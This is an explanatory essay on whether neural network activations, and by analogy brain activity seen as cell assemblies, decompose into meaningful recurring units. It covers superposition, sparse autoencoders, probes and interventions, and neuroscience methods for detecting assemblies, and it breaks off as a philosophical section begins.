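# Do neural network activations decompose into meaningful recurring units?

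## What the claim says, and the seven claims inside it

A neural network is a mathematical function that turns an input, such as a sentence or a photograph, into an output, such as a guess at the next word or the name of an object. It works in stages called layers. A typical layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, multiplies it by a table of weights learned in training, applies a simple nonlinear function and outputs a new list. The list a layer produces for one input is its activation vector. A list of m numbers is also a point in m-dimensional space, and in a large language model m is often in the thousands.

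The claim is that each activation vector is the sum of a few items from a large fixed stock. The same items are supposed to recur across inputs, and each to stand for something a person could name, such as "this text is in French" or "this text mentions a dog". Much research in interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, assumes some version of this claim.

The obvious candidates for the units are the individual numbers. Many layers apply a nonlinear function to each number separately, and a single number in such a layer is called a neuron. The simplest such function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Some neurons respond to one clean property of the input, such as a left-facing curve or a dog's snout. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) remarks that it would be convenient if every neuron did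 this, but many respond to several apparently unrelated things. Researchers call these neurons polysemantic. The most famous one, in an image classifier called InceptionV1, responds to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Polysemantic neurons led researchers to look for the units in directions that run across many neurons at once.

"No apparent connection" is a judgement, though, and can be wrong. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its standard examples, and that the cat-and-car neuron detects a V shape. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, objected that the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*. Both men can look at the same neuron and images and still disagree, because neither determines how broad a single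 meaning can be.

### Why "decomposes" is empty by itself

Every vector decomposes, and in endlessly many ways. Take a layer with two neurons and the activation (3, 1):

(3, 1) = 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (0, 1)

(3, 1) = 2 × (1, 1) + 1 × (1, −1)

The top line splits the activation by neuron, and the bottom line splits it along two diagonal directions. Both splits are exact, and so is a split along any other two directions that aren't parallel.

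The next layer computes the same result in either set of coordinates, so we can't use that result to choose between them. Suppose the layer reads the activation (3, 1) with weights 1 and 2, giving 1 × 3 + 2 × 1 = 5. Written along the diagonals, the activation is (2, 1), the matching weights are 3 and −1, and the result is again 3 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 5. More generally, Elhage and colleagues point out that if you multiply the activations by any invertible matrix and the weights that follow by its inverse, you get an identical model with entirely different coordinates. This applies to the residual stream of a transformer (the design behind current language models), the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to.

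A nonlinear function that acts on each number separately makes the choice of axes matter. A ReLU turns (3, −1) into (3, 0). Along the diagonals, the same vector is 1 × (1, 1) + 2 × (1, −1), and a ReLU applied to those coefficients would change nothing because both are positive. So the neuron axes in such a layer are special. Elhage and colleagues call them a privileged basis, and add that this makes features more likely to line up with neurons but doesn't guarantee it.

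The substantive claim is therefore that one decomposition is privileged, meaning that something about the network or its data singles it out. One activation is not enough to do this, but many together might be. Suppose five inputs give (2, 2), (1, 1), (3, −3), (1, −1) and (3, 1). Split by neuron, each needs two nonzero numbers. Split along the diagonals, the first four need only one. This is a reason to choose the diagonals if we prefer explanations with few active units. But that preference is an added assumption, and a different one (say, that the first direction should capture as much of the variance as possible) can pick different directions from the same data. No decomposition is unique without some such assumption, so the result is only as credible as the assumption behind it.

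The claim usually concerns a dictionary, a fixed set of directions called atoms, which may far outnumber the m dimensions of the activation space. People often call this a "feature basis", but the term is loose because a basis has exactly m members and gives each vector exactly one set of coefficients. With a dictionary, an activation can have many sets of coefficients even when the atoms are fixed. For example, given the atoms (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), the activation (3, 1) can have coefficients (3, 1, 0), (2, 0, 1), (2.5, 0.5, 0.5), or any others on the same line. Requiring as few atoms as possible rules out most of these solutions, but the first two still tie because each uses two atoms.

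Researchers accept this extra trouble because of the superposition hypothesis, which holds that networks store more features than they have dimensions. Polysemantic neurons alone would not make it necessary. In *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) take two features stored on two neurons, one each, and rotate the arrangement by 45 degrees. Both neurons now respond to both features, but the two feature directions are still at right angles, so an ordinary basis of two vectors recovers everything.

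### What counts as a feature

The units are supposed to be features, a term with several conflicting definitions. Elhage and colleagues considered three. Under the broadest, a feature is any function of the input. This is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features, "cat" and "car". Under the second, a feature is a property that a person can understand. This excludes properties that a network may have learned but people have no words for yet, such as a chemical structure that AlphaFold, a model that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on. Under the third, which they kept in mind for the paper, a feature is a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular and did not firmly commit to it.

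A further definition is that features are the variables in the algorithm that the network runs. Researchers tend to give this one when asked, according to the essay *Or, partly against discussion about generic "features" in mechanistic interpretability*. It is probably the definition most people would like to use, but it is hard to apply even to very small networks. One group studied a network trained on modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, and checked one of its stages on every possible input. They concluded that the stage multiplied sines and cosines, but did not explain how. A later hypothesis was that it approximated (x+y)²/4 and (x−y)²/4 and took the difference, which equals xy. Later work found that it was approximating a trigonometric integral. If the account of the variables can change twice for a network that researchers can test exhaustively, the variables in a language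 model will be hard to identify.

The same essay describes a case in which the definitions give different results. A network processes pictures of four kinds of object: red cubes, red eggs, blue cubes and blue eggs. One layer represents colour and shape, and the next uses them to choose a word. Suppose, for illustration, that red adds 3 along a first direction and blue subtracts 3, while cube adds 4 along a second direction and egg subtracts 4. A red cube then sits at (3, 4), a blue cube at (−3, 4), a red egg at (3, −4) and a blue egg at (−3, −4).

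The definition by variables gives two features, colour and shape. The definition by nameable properties also counts the four kinds of object, because "red cube" is as easy to name as "red". It is unclear what a large enough network would do. It might well give each kind of object its own neuron, and with enough neurons it could give one to every picture in the training set. The essay treats these as points on a spectrum from memorising single inputs, through sorting inputs into cases, to representing the real variables of the computation. It argues that the middle of the spectrum is useful in its own right, because someone who knows that a network treats all red cubes alike has fewer things to test.

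Real neurons show a similar split. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that is active on a prompt about a password-cracking tool and on one about the fourth Gospel. These inputs have little in common, but the neuron's role in the computation is simple. On both prompts it pushes the model towards the word "John", for John the Ripper and John the Evangelist. An automated description of what activates the neuron does not mention John.

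In a neutral sense, a "feature" is a property or variable that the network itself is hypothesized to represent. This leaves open whether any features exist and which of the definitions above would identify them.

### The seven claims

Write m for the number of dimensions of a layer, d for the number of features and k for the number active on one input. The usual formula says that the activation a for an input x is approximately

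a(x) ≈ f₁(x)w₁ + f₂(x)w₂ + … + f_d(x)w_d

where each f is the value of a feature on that input, each w is the fixed direction that goes with it, and all but k of the values are zero. People who assert that activations decompose into meaningful units usually mean this formula and a good deal more. Seven claims are worth separating.

1. *Additivity*: an activation is a sum of fixed directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A feature whose direction changed according to what else was active would count against it.
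2. *Overcompleteness*: there are more features than dimensions, d > m. The claim fails for a layer if m directions or fewer, perhaps simply the neurons, do the same explanatory work.
3. *Meaningfulness*: each unit stands for something a person can name, on its weak activations as well as its strongest. Units whose activity no short description predicts would count against this. So would random directions that earned equally good descriptions.
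4. *Uniqueness*: the data and the stated assumptions fix the directions, apart from their order, sign and scale. Two dictionaries that rebuild the activations equally well from different atoms are evidence against it.
5. *One-dimensionality*: each feature is a single number, more or less of one thing. The hour of the day, if a network laid it out as a circle, would need two numbers that mean little separately.
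6. *Completeness*: the units account for the whole activation apart from noise. The counter-evidence would be a remainder that persists as the dictionary grows and that the network needs.
7. *Use*: later layers compute with these units. A unit that a researcher can read and that no later layer reads would be a counterexample.

Some of these claims are already disputed. On uniqueness, Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* reports that learning a small set of features gives a coarse view of the model, while learning a large set gives a finer one. This could mean that the sets describe a single structure at different levels of detail, or that there is no single structure to find. On use, Cammarata disputes his own earlier interpretation of InceptionV1. He and a colleague had found a car feature that seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and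 they interpreted this as the network storing the car there for later neurons to recover. He now says that no later neuron uses that combination.

Some of these claims can hold while others fail. The neurons of any layer satisfy additivity and completeness whether or not they mean anything, because an activation vector is always the sum of its components along the neuron axes. A dictionary with one atom for each of twenty stored pictures is additive and complete on those pictures, and it is overcomplete if the layer has fewer than twenty dimensions, but none of its units recurs on a new picture. The clock-face layout could be meaningful, complete and in constant use without being one-dimensional.

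Of the seven claims, people most often conflate additivity and meaningfulness. The essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* points out that if strong versions of both were true, a large enough catalogue of features would completely describe the model. In the comments, its author adds that the two are logically independent. Everything in a network might correspond to an interpretable feature and still be stored in a format more complicated than a sum.

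*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) argues that most neurons in the language model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B have a single computational role, or one that heavily outweighs the rest, and that short descriptions predict when they fire. It allows that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. If the paper is broadly right, many neurons in the layers it examined are meaningful units that the model uses, and finding them doesn't require a dictionary larger than the layer.

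### How a sparse autoencoder works

Most of the evidence about these claims comes from one tool, the sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few atoms. It also learns the atoms themselves during training, without researchers specifying what to look for.

It has two halves. The encoder computes one number per atom: it multiplies the activation by a set of weights, adds a constant and applies a ReLU, so that most of the numbers come out as zero. Each of these numbers, together with its atom, is a latent. A latent is a candidate for a feature and no more than that until someone tests it. The decoder then multiplies each atom by its number and adds up the results. Training adjusts both halves to reduce a loss with two terms:

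loss = (squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt version) + λ × (sum of the latents' values)

The second term is the sparsity rule. It penalizes every active latent, and the constant λ sets the strength of the penalty. The atoms must have a fixed length, usually 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by making the latent values tiny and the atoms very long. Some designs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest values.

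For example, an autoencoder for the two-dimensional layer with the cubes and eggs could have four atoms, one pointing toward each kind of object: (0.6, 0.8) for red cubes, (−0.6, 0.8) for blue cubes, (0.6, −0.8) for red eggs, and (−0.6, −0.8) for blue eggs. Each encoder weight vector is 1.5 times the matching atom, and the constant is −2.5. A red cube produces the activation vector (3, 4).

- The red-cube latent computes 0.9 × 3 + 1.2 × 4 − 2.5 = 5.
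- The blue-cube latent computes −0.9 × 3 + 1.2 × 4 − 2.5 = −0.4, which the ReLU turns into 0.
- The two egg latents come out at −4.6 and −10, so they are 0 as well.

The decoder returns 5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3, 4), an exact copy of the activation. With λ = 0.1, the loss is 0 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. A slightly unusual red cube at (3.5, 4) gives a latent value of 5.45 and a rebuilt vector of (3.27, 4.36). The squared error of about 0.18 measures the part of the activation that this dictionary misses.

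Now suppose the four atoms had been red, blue, cube and egg, lying along the two axes. This dictionary also rebuilds (3, 4) exactly, with a value of 3 for red and 4 for cube. Its penalty is 0.1 × 7 = 0.7, against 0.5 for the dictionary of objects. The penalties are the same for the other three kinds of object, so training pushes the dictionary towards the object atoms even though, by construction, the network computes with colour and shape. The essay about generic features suggests a similar outcome, in which a sparse autoencoder of growing width might move from two property features to four object features and finally to one feature per picture. A low loss is therefore evidence that the dictionary is compact in a particular sense, but it doesn't establish whether the network uses the same units.

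### Probes and interventions

To build a probe, a researcher names a property in advance, collects inputs with and without it, and trains a simple classifier or regression to predict the property from the activations. The layman's guide *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives the example of a network with three neurons whose average activation on cat-related inputs is (0.8, 0, 0.35). That average defines a direction. The probe scores a new activation by multiplying it by this average entry by entry and adding the results. An activation of (0.7, 0.1, 0.4) scores 0.70 and (0.1, 0.9, 0) scores 0.08, so only the first looks cat-related. In practice, probes usually learn their weights from labelled examples. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) limited each probe to k neurons. Setting k = 1 shows which individual neurons carry the most information about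 a property.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the network may never use it. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features share one dimension. No linear readout explains more than half of the variance of either feature, however rarely the features occur, but the share explained by a readout with a ReLU approaches 100% as they become rare.

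To find out what a network uses, researchers have to change something and watch the output. These changes are called interventions, and there are three common ones.

Ablation removes part of an activation, usually by setting it to zero or to its average. When Tigges and colleagues ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations on each pass through their model, its prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. This is decent evidence that the model's predictions depend mostly on the strong activations.

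Patching copies part of an activation from one input into the network's run on another. In the toy layer, someone could copy the first coordinate from a blue cube into the run on a red cube, which changes (3, 4) to (−3, 4). If the network then answers "blue cube", the colour coordinate affects its output. But the dictionary of objects also puts a blue cube at (−3, 4), so the two-feature and four-feature accounts both predict this answer, and the test can't distinguish between them.

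To steer a model, researchers add a chosen direction to its activations, at a chosen strength, and check whether its behaviour shifts as the direction's supposed meaning predicts. Neurons in a transformer already do much the same thing, since each adds one fixed vector to the residual stream, scaled by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, report that the neurons' vectors steer a model about as well as vectors trained for steering.

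Shi and colleagues grade the resulting evidence on six levels. At the first and lowest level, some readout does better than guessing. At the second, the readout is accurate to a stated tolerance. At the third, the directions themselves are recovered. At the fourth, the rebuilt activations can replace the originals without changing the model's behaviour. At the fifth, interventions change behaviour through the route that the account describes. At the sixth, the account predicts the results of changes that nobody used to construct it.

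## Cell assemblies: the same claim about brains

Neuroscientists have asked this question about brains since the 1940s. If you count how often each of a hundred neurons fires over a few milliseconds, you get a list of a hundred numbers, the counterpart of an activation vector. The proposed units are cell assemblies, groups of neurons that repeatedly fire together. In most versions of the idea, each assembly stands for something.

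### Hebb's proposal

In *The Organization of Behavior*, the psychologist Donald Hebb (1949) describes a man who had an IQ of at least 160 after losing a prefrontal lobe, and a woman who scored 115 after losing the entire right half of her cortex. These cases are hard to explain if each concept depends on one cell or one pathway. Theorists at the other extreme treated the cortex as a uniform medium in which particular cells didn't matter. Hebb wanted a theory in between, where a concept depends on particular cells but no single one of them is essential.

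Hebb based his mechanism on the assumption that when cell A repeatedly helps to fire cell B, some growth or chemical change makes A better at firing B. He guessed that the points of contact between the cells grow, but said that the theory didn't depend on this detail.

Suppose an animal looks at the same thing many times. Each look excites the same region of the primary visual cortex, the first part of the cortex to receive signals from the eyes. Fibres from that region spread widely into the next area, where a cell is more likely to fire if it receives input from two excited points than from one. So the same scattered set of cells tends to fire each time. Some of these cells happen to connect with each other, and by Hebb's assumption those connections strengthen until they form closed loops.

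Hebb compared the assembly to an irregular three-dimensional lattice. Activity can travel around it by many routes, so the activity can outlast the stimulus, whereas activity in one short loop would die out in less than a hundredth of a second. Once the assembly exists, either the stimulus or another assembly can set it off. Hebb called a series of these activations a phase sequence and identified it with thought.

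Hebb's assemblies recur, mean something and affect what happens next. Hebb didn't claim that the brain's activity at a given moment is a sum of assemblies. Later researchers added that claim when they needed a way to find assemblies.

*Neural syntax* (Buzsáki, 2010) points out that Hebb's original proposal also lacked a mechanism to stop activity from spreading to the whole network and circulating forever. If every cell fires, the network can hold at most one assembly, so something has to keep the cells outside the active assembly quiet. Milner (1957) conceded that Hebb hadn't derived his constructs rigorously, but thought that many of Hebb's broader principles were valid whatever the exact neural mechanisms.

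### What "assembly" has come to mean

Hebb did not specify the size, duration or location of an assembly, and later writers have defined them differently. *Thinking in circuits*, which defends assemblies as the building blocks of cognition, notes that some accounts place them in a small piece of brain and others spread them over distant areas. Russo and Durstewitz (2017), in *Cell assemblies at multiple time scales with arbitrary lag constellations*, found the term applied to groups of neurons whose spikes (brief electrical pulses) coincide almost exactly, to groups that fire in a fixed order with delays, and to groups that raise their average firing rate for a while. Four neurons that always fire in the same order, 20 milliseconds apart, would therefore be an assembly under the second definition but not the first.

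Buzsáki argued that we can't say which neurons belong together until we specify what receives their output. He called the receiver a reader. In the simplest case it is a single neuron, which in the waking cortex adds up its inputs over roughly 10 to 30 milliseconds. The neurons whose spikes arrive within that window and make the reader fire are an assembly for that reader. Unlike in Hebb's account, they don't have to be connected to each other. If two combinations of neurons produce the same response in a reader, they are equivalent for that reader, even if another reader responds to them differently.

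This definition requires later cells to use the group's activity, so a group that no cell reads isn't an assembly. It also means that neural activity has no single correct decomposition into units, because the units depend on the reader. But it makes the claim testable, because you can look for a reader and check whether it responds to the group as a group.

### Finding an assembly in a recording

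*Neuronal Assembly Detection and Cell Membership Specification by Principal Component Analysis* (Lopes-dos-Santos, Conde-Ocazionez et al., 2011) describes a common procedure for finding assemblies without deciding in advance what they represent.

1. Divide the recording into short time bins and count each neuron's spikes in each bin.
2. Rescale each neuron's counts to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1, so that busy neurons don't dominate.
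3. Compute the correlation between every pair of neurons. With N neurons this gives an N-by-N table, the correlation matrix.
4. Find the principal components of the matrix, which are its eigenvectors. Each one is a list of N weights, one per neuron, and its eigenvalue is the variance of the activity along that direction. The first component has the largest variance, and each later one has the largest variance available at right angles to those before it.

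Independent neurons will still show some correlation by chance, so the procedure needs a threshold. The Marčenko-Pastur distribution, a result from random matrix theory, gives the range in which the eigenvalues should fall if the neurons are independent. With N neurons and B time bins, the upper limit is (1 + √(N/B))². For 20 neurons and 8,000 bins, that is 1.05², or about 1.10.

Suppose four of the 20 neurons have a correlation of 0.1 with each other and none with the rest. Their shared activity gives an eigenvalue of 1 + 3 × 0.1 = 1.3, which is above the limit. If the correlation were 0.03, the eigenvalue would be 1.09 and the procedure would miss the group. The number of eigenvalues above the limit is the estimated number of assemblies.

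This method counts assemblies correctly in simulations when their members fire strongly enough. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues simulated 32 neurons and found that one eigenvalue exceeded the limit when they planted one assembly, and three did when they planted three. In simulations with 40 neurons and up to ten assemblies, the count was correct if members fired at least five spikes per bin when their assembly was active, compared with a background rate of one. With weaker bursts, the count was too low.

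An N-by-N matrix has only N eigenvalues, so this procedure can never find more assemblies than neurons, and it usually finds far fewer. Because of this limit, it can't test the overcompleteness claim that a brain has more units than neurons.

### Assemblies that share neurons

Principal components can misrepresent assemblies that share neurons. Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues simulated one assembly made up of neurons 5 to 9 and another made up of neurons 8 to 12. Because both assemblies include neurons 8 and 9, their directions aren't at right angles. Principal components have to be at right angles, so they can't match both.

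If the assemblies are equally strong, then by symmetry one component gives all eight neurons weights of the same sign. The other gives neurons 5, 6 and 7 positive weights, neurons 10, 11 and 12 negative weights, and the shared neurons zero weight. Neither component is an assembly, and both respond when either assembly fires. In the simulation, the components failed to separate the two assemblies' activity over time. This is a serious problem because most neurons in the neocortex and hippocampus (a region important for memory and navigation) probably take part in several assemblies.

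Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues dealt with it by working out which neurons belonged together from the whole space that the significant components span, instead of from one component at a time. Several of the same researchers later turned to independent component analysis. *An investigation of Hebbian phase sequences as assembly graphs* (Almeida-Filho, Lopes-dos-Santos and colleagues, 2014) describes this method as keeping the components above the limit, then searching the space they span for directions along which the activity is statistically independent.

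Independence is a stronger condition than zero correlation. Suppose two assemblies each produce a signal of 10 in 1% of bins and 0 in the rest, and never fire in the same bin. An equal mixture of the two signals, scaled to keep the average square the same, has a value of about 7.1 in 2% of bins. The average square is 1 for both the pure signals and the mixture, so a method that uses only variance can't distinguish them. But the average fourth power is 100 for a pure signal and 50 for the mixture. A method that favors rare, large peaks will therefore pick out the pure signals, even if the assemblies share neurons.

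Independent component analysis also assumes that assemblies become active independently of each other. This fits poorly with Hebb's theory, in which assemblies activate one another. If two assemblies nearly always fire in the same time bin, the analysis will probably merge them into one.

The number of assemblies found also depends on the time bin. Almeida-Filho and colleagues tried bins from 2 to 256 milliseconds and found fewer assemblies as the bins got wider. One assembly found with 16-millisecond bins split into two with 4-millisecond bins. The two parts sometimes fired in sequence and sometimes separately, and their weights fell on almost entirely different neurons. The researchers chose 5 milliseconds as a compromise. Similarly, Anthropic observed that a larger dictionary gives a finer view of a language model. In both cases, a setting the researcher picks affects how many units there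 seem to be.

### Tests with a known answer

Nobody knows the true assemblies in a real brain, so researchers test methods for detecting them on simulated recordings. *Detecting neural assemblies in calcium imaging data* (Mölter, Avitan and Goodhill, 2018) compared eight algorithms on simulations of calcium imaging, which tracks neurons' activity by the light from a fluorescent indicator. This technique can record hundreds of neurons or more but blurs the timing of their spikes. A typical simulation had 469 neurons and ten assemblies of about 16 neurons each.

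Two versions of independent component analysis and a method that clusters similar moments of activity did well. Two other algorithms found more assemblies as the researchers added neurons, even though the true number stayed at ten. Another often found the right number of assemblies but assigned the wrong neurons to them, so a correct count is weak evidence of a correct decomposition. All eight algorithms got worse as the assemblies overlapped more. Mölter and colleagues concluded that some earlier results might need re-evaluation.

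*Bayesian inference of neuronal assemblies* (Diana, Sainsbury and Meyer, 2019) objects that methods based on principal components assume that the number of assemblies equals the number of significant components. Its alternative method models how assemblies produce spikes, then infers the most probable grouping of neurons, including the number of groups. The method recovered all five assemblies in a test with 500 neurons, where each neuron had a 60% chance of firing when its assembly was active and an 8% chance when it was not. However, it assumes that each neuron belongs to exactly one assembly, so it does not allow for overlapping assemblies, which are a major problem for methods based on principal components.

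Russo and Durstewitz planted five kinds of assembly in one simulation, from exactly synchronous spikes to slow rises in firing rate, and their algorithm found all of them. The algorithm became unreliable when an assembly contributed less than about 4% of the spikes, or when the simulation assigned more than about 30% of spikes to the wrong neuron. It mistakenly put only about 0.5% of neurons in an assembly.

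Tests like these are necessary, but they all start by putting assemblies into the data. They show how often an algorithm finds assemblies that exist, but much less about what it would output for a brain organised in some other way.

### What the recordings show

In many animals and brain areas, researchers find groups of neurons that fire together more than expected by chance. These assemblies appear both in activity evoked by a stimulus and in spontaneous activity, which occurs without one, and Mölter and colleagues note that the two kinds of assembly are often similar. A stimulus can make unrelated neurons fire together by driving them all at once, but that explanation is less plausible for spontaneous activity.

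Almeida-Filho and colleagues recorded from five rats before, during and after the rats explored four new objects. In one rat, they recorded 82 neurons and found ten assemblies in each period. Most assemblies in one period matched exactly one assembly in the next. On average, only one assembly per rat first appeared during exploration and persisted afterwards. However, the order in which the assemblies fired changed. The researchers took this to support Hebb's idea that stable assemblies fire in changing sequences, but they recorded for only about an hour before and after the 20-minute exploration, which is a short time in which to look for new assemblies.

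Russo and Durstewitz compared three areas of the rat brain and found no universal coding scheme. Assemblies in the entorhinal cortex, which exchanges signals with the hippocampus, mostly had a precision of 15 to 50 milliseconds. In the anterior cingulate cortex, at the front of the brain, broad changes in activity over 120 to 700 milliseconds dominated. Part of the hippocampus had assemblies at scales from 30 to 1,500 milliseconds, but those slower than 100 milliseconds appeared only when the rats had to remember which side to choose next. Over 90% of the neurons recorded in that part of the hippocampus belonged to some assembly, compared with 30–50% in the anterior cingulate.

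This counts against a single kind of unit with a fixed duration, but not against a looser definition of assemblies, which is easier to satisfy. If an assembly can last 15 milliseconds or 1.5 seconds, and can be simultaneous firing, a sequence or a slow rise in firing rate, it is hard to say what a recording without assemblies would look like unless the neurons fired independently.

Some of these assemblies did have clear correlates. Several in the hippocampus were active when the rat was in a particular place, or whenever it received a reward, regardless of location. Individual neurons didn't always share their assembly's place preference, so someone studying them one by one could miss what the assembly's activity was related to. The membership lists are also incomplete. According to *Integration of rate and phase codes by hippocampal cell-assemblies supports flexible encoding*, which uses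 the same algorithm, recording more neurons would change the number and size of the assemblies.

### Sparse coding of natural images

Other researchers asked what units a brain ought to use, given what it sees. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code for natural images* (1996), Bruno Olshausen and David Field took small patches from photographs of natural scenes and looked for a set of patterns that could rebuild every patch from a few of them. Like a sparse autoencoder's loss, theirs combined the squared error of the rebuilt patch with a penalty that favours coefficients near zero. Instead of using an encoder, they solved for the best coefficients for each patch.

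They trained 192 patterns on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Most came to look like short edges or bars, each confined to one part of the patch, with its own angle and width. Simple cells, a common type of neuron in the primary visual cortex, respond to roughly the same shapes. Principal components of the same kind of data look like waves that extend across the whole patch. So the sparsity penalty helped produce the edge-like patterns, which nobody had told the algorithm to look for.

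The result shows that sparse coding of natural images is sufficient to produce units like simple cells, but not that the visual cortex does sparse coding. Anthony Bell and Terrence Sejnowski (1997), in *The "independent components" of natural scenes are edge filters*, obtained similar edge patterns by looking for independent components, so we can't tell from the patterns alone which objective, if any, the brain pursues. Olshausen and Field decomposed photographs, not neural activity. Their units correspond to single neurons, and their experiment left open whether groups of neurons form further units.

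It did give later researchers a method, though. In *A unifying framework from neural superposition to sparse interpretable codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) propose using sparse coding to separate features that a network has mixed together, and connect this to longstanding questions about coding in brains.

### Neurons that mix variables

Some of the best evidence against tidy units comes from the prefrontal cortex, which is involved in planning and working memory. In *The importance of mixed selectivity in complex cognitive tasks* (2013), Mattia Rigotti, Omri Barak and colleagues analysed recordings of 237 neurons from two monkeys. The monkeys saw two of four possible objects, one after the other, and then had to either recognise the sequence or reproduce it. The 12 possible sequences and two tasks made 24 conditions.

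Many neurons responded to combinations of object, position in the sequence and task, and these responses weren't the sum of separate effects, a property called nonlinear mixed selectivity. After the researchers removed each neuron's average preference for one task over the other, they could still decode the task from the population, because the neurons' responses to combinations still contained information about it.

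The cubes and eggs show why such neurons might be useful to a brain. Suppose one neuron has the value 1 for red objects and 0 for blue ones, and another has the value 1 for cubes and 0 for eggs. No weighted sum of the two, compared with a threshold, can separate red cubes and blue eggs from red eggs and blue cubes. Now suppose a third neuron has the value 1 only for red cubes. The sum 1 − red − cube + 2 × (red cube) is 1 for red cubes and blue eggs and 0 for the other two kinds. The mixed neuron adds a dimension that lets a later neuron separate the two groups in a single step.

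Rigotti and colleagues estimated dimensionality by counting the ways a weighted sum of neural activity could sort the conditions into two groups. On trials the monkeys got right, the dimensionality was close to the maximum the conditions allowed. On error trials it fell, even though the objects' identities could still be decoded. The mixing therefore seems to matter for behaviour.

This is a problem for the view that prefrontal activity is a sum of fixed directions, one for each task variable. The activity can still be described as a sum if each combination of variables gets its own direction, just as each of the four kinds of object could have one. But if 24 conditions need nearly 24 directions, the decomposition is not much shorter than a list of the conditions.

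Defenders of assemblies can reply that a neuron belonging to several assemblies will look mixed when studied alone. The hippocampal neurons whose preferences differed from those of their assemblies looked mixed in this way. But this doesn't explain the high dimensionality of the whole population unless there are about as many assemblies as conditions.

### Too many dimensions for a short list

Carsen Stringer, Marius Pachitariu and colleagues (2019), in *High-dimensional geometry of population responses in visual cortex*, used far more stimuli. They recorded about 10,000 neurons at once in the visual cortex while showing mice 2,800 natural images twice each. They computed principal components from one showing and measured how closely activity along each component agreed between the two showings. Noise differs from one showing to the next, so this comparison cancels it out and leaves the variance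 due to the image.

The variance of the nth component was roughly proportional to 1/n across hundreds of components, with no cutoff after which only noise remained. If this held exactly, the first ten components would account for only 43% of the variance in the first 500, and the first hundred would account for 76%.

Stringer and colleagues also derived a limit on how slowly the variance could decay. If the stimuli vary along d dimensions, the variance has to fall faster than 1/n raised to the power 1 + 2/d, or tiny changes in an image would produce disproportionate changes in the activity. For natural images d is large, so the limit is close to 1/n, and the measured decay was slightly faster. For stimuli that vary in only one way, such as the angle of a grating, the exponent has to exceed 3. When they used simpler stimuli, the variance fell faster, as predicted.

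A spectrum like this makes assemblies hard to count. The Marčenko-Pastur limit falls as the recording gets longer, so longer recordings of the same neurons would keep revealing more components. The spectrum is strong evidence against a short list of units that accounts for nearly all of the activity, but not against a long list, since a thousand assemblies with no shared members and variances of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on would produce exactly this spectrum. We also can't tell from the spectrum whether any of the directions mean anything.

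### Paths instead of parts

Some neuroscientists prefer to describe population activity as a point moving along a trajectory, often on a curve or surface with far fewer dimensions than there are neurons. Mark Churchland, John Cunningham and colleagues (2012), in *Neural population dynamics during reaching*, recorded from the motor and premotor cortex of monkeys as they reached for targets. Single neurons had complicated responses that were hard to label. But when the researchers reduced the population activity to six principal components, they found planes in which it rotated in a consistent direction across different reaches. On this account, the activity changes according to a simple rule, but it may not be made up of parts that can be named.

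The neurons that track which way an animal is facing are a clearer case. Rishidev Chaudhuri, Berk Gerçek and colleagues found that the activity of these neurons in mice lies on a ring, and that position on the ring matches the direction of the head (*The intrinsic attractor manifold and population dynamics of a canonical cognitive circuit across waking and sleep*, 2019). A method for finding assemblies could divide the ring into arcs and treat each arc as a unit. The arcs would recur and be meaningful, but their number and boundaries would depend on the method.

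Buzsáki answers that a trajectory is a string of assemblies, much as a sentence is a string of words, with fast brain rhythms separating one assembly from the next. He cites work on the hippocampus in which researchers used the activity of other neurons to predict when a given neuron would spike. The predictions were best with a time window of about 10 to 30 milliseconds, which is about as long as a neuron takes to add up its inputs. This is decent evidence for a preferred time scale, but I wouldn't treat it as evidence of separate assemblies, because a smooth path that changes direction on the same time scale would presumably give a similar result.

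The most direct defence comes from *Adaptive communication between cell assemblies and “reader” neurons shapes flexible brain dynamics* (Pompili, Todorova and colleagues, 2025), a search for reader neurons. The team recorded from the prefrontal cortex and the amygdala, a region involved in emotional learning, in four sleeping rats. They used principal and independent component analysis to find candidate assemblies, and 99% of the assemblies matched when they analysed two halves of the data separately. They then looked for neurons in the other region that fired 10 to 30 milliseconds after an assembly, which is how long signals take to travel between the two. They found 347 pairs of a prefrontal assembly and an amygdala reader, and 502 pairs of an amygdala assembly and a prefrontal reader.

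Pompili and colleagues tested whether readers respond to an assembly as a unit, or whether the assembly is just a label for members that influence readers independently. Readers still responded when the one or two most influential members were silent, and their response to the whole assembly was larger than the sum of their responses to the members. Two spikes from different members also had more effect than two from the same member, but only if they came less than about 25 milliseconds apart. When the rats learned new associations, some of the links between assemblies and readers changed.

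These results support the claim that later cells use assemblies as units, at least in this circuit. But the researchers didn't switch any assembly off, and they explain that current techniques can't silence a chosen group of neurons only when they fire together. Without that experiment, a third region that drives both the assembly and, slightly later, its reader could still explain some of the pairs.

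## Can a distributed representation have discrete parts? The philosophical argument

An assembly is a part of the brain's activity that an experimenter could in principle find and switch off. In the late 1980s, philosophers began to argue about networks that might have no such parts. The debate was about connectionism, which modelled the mind using networks of simple units, the forerunners of today's artificial neural networks.

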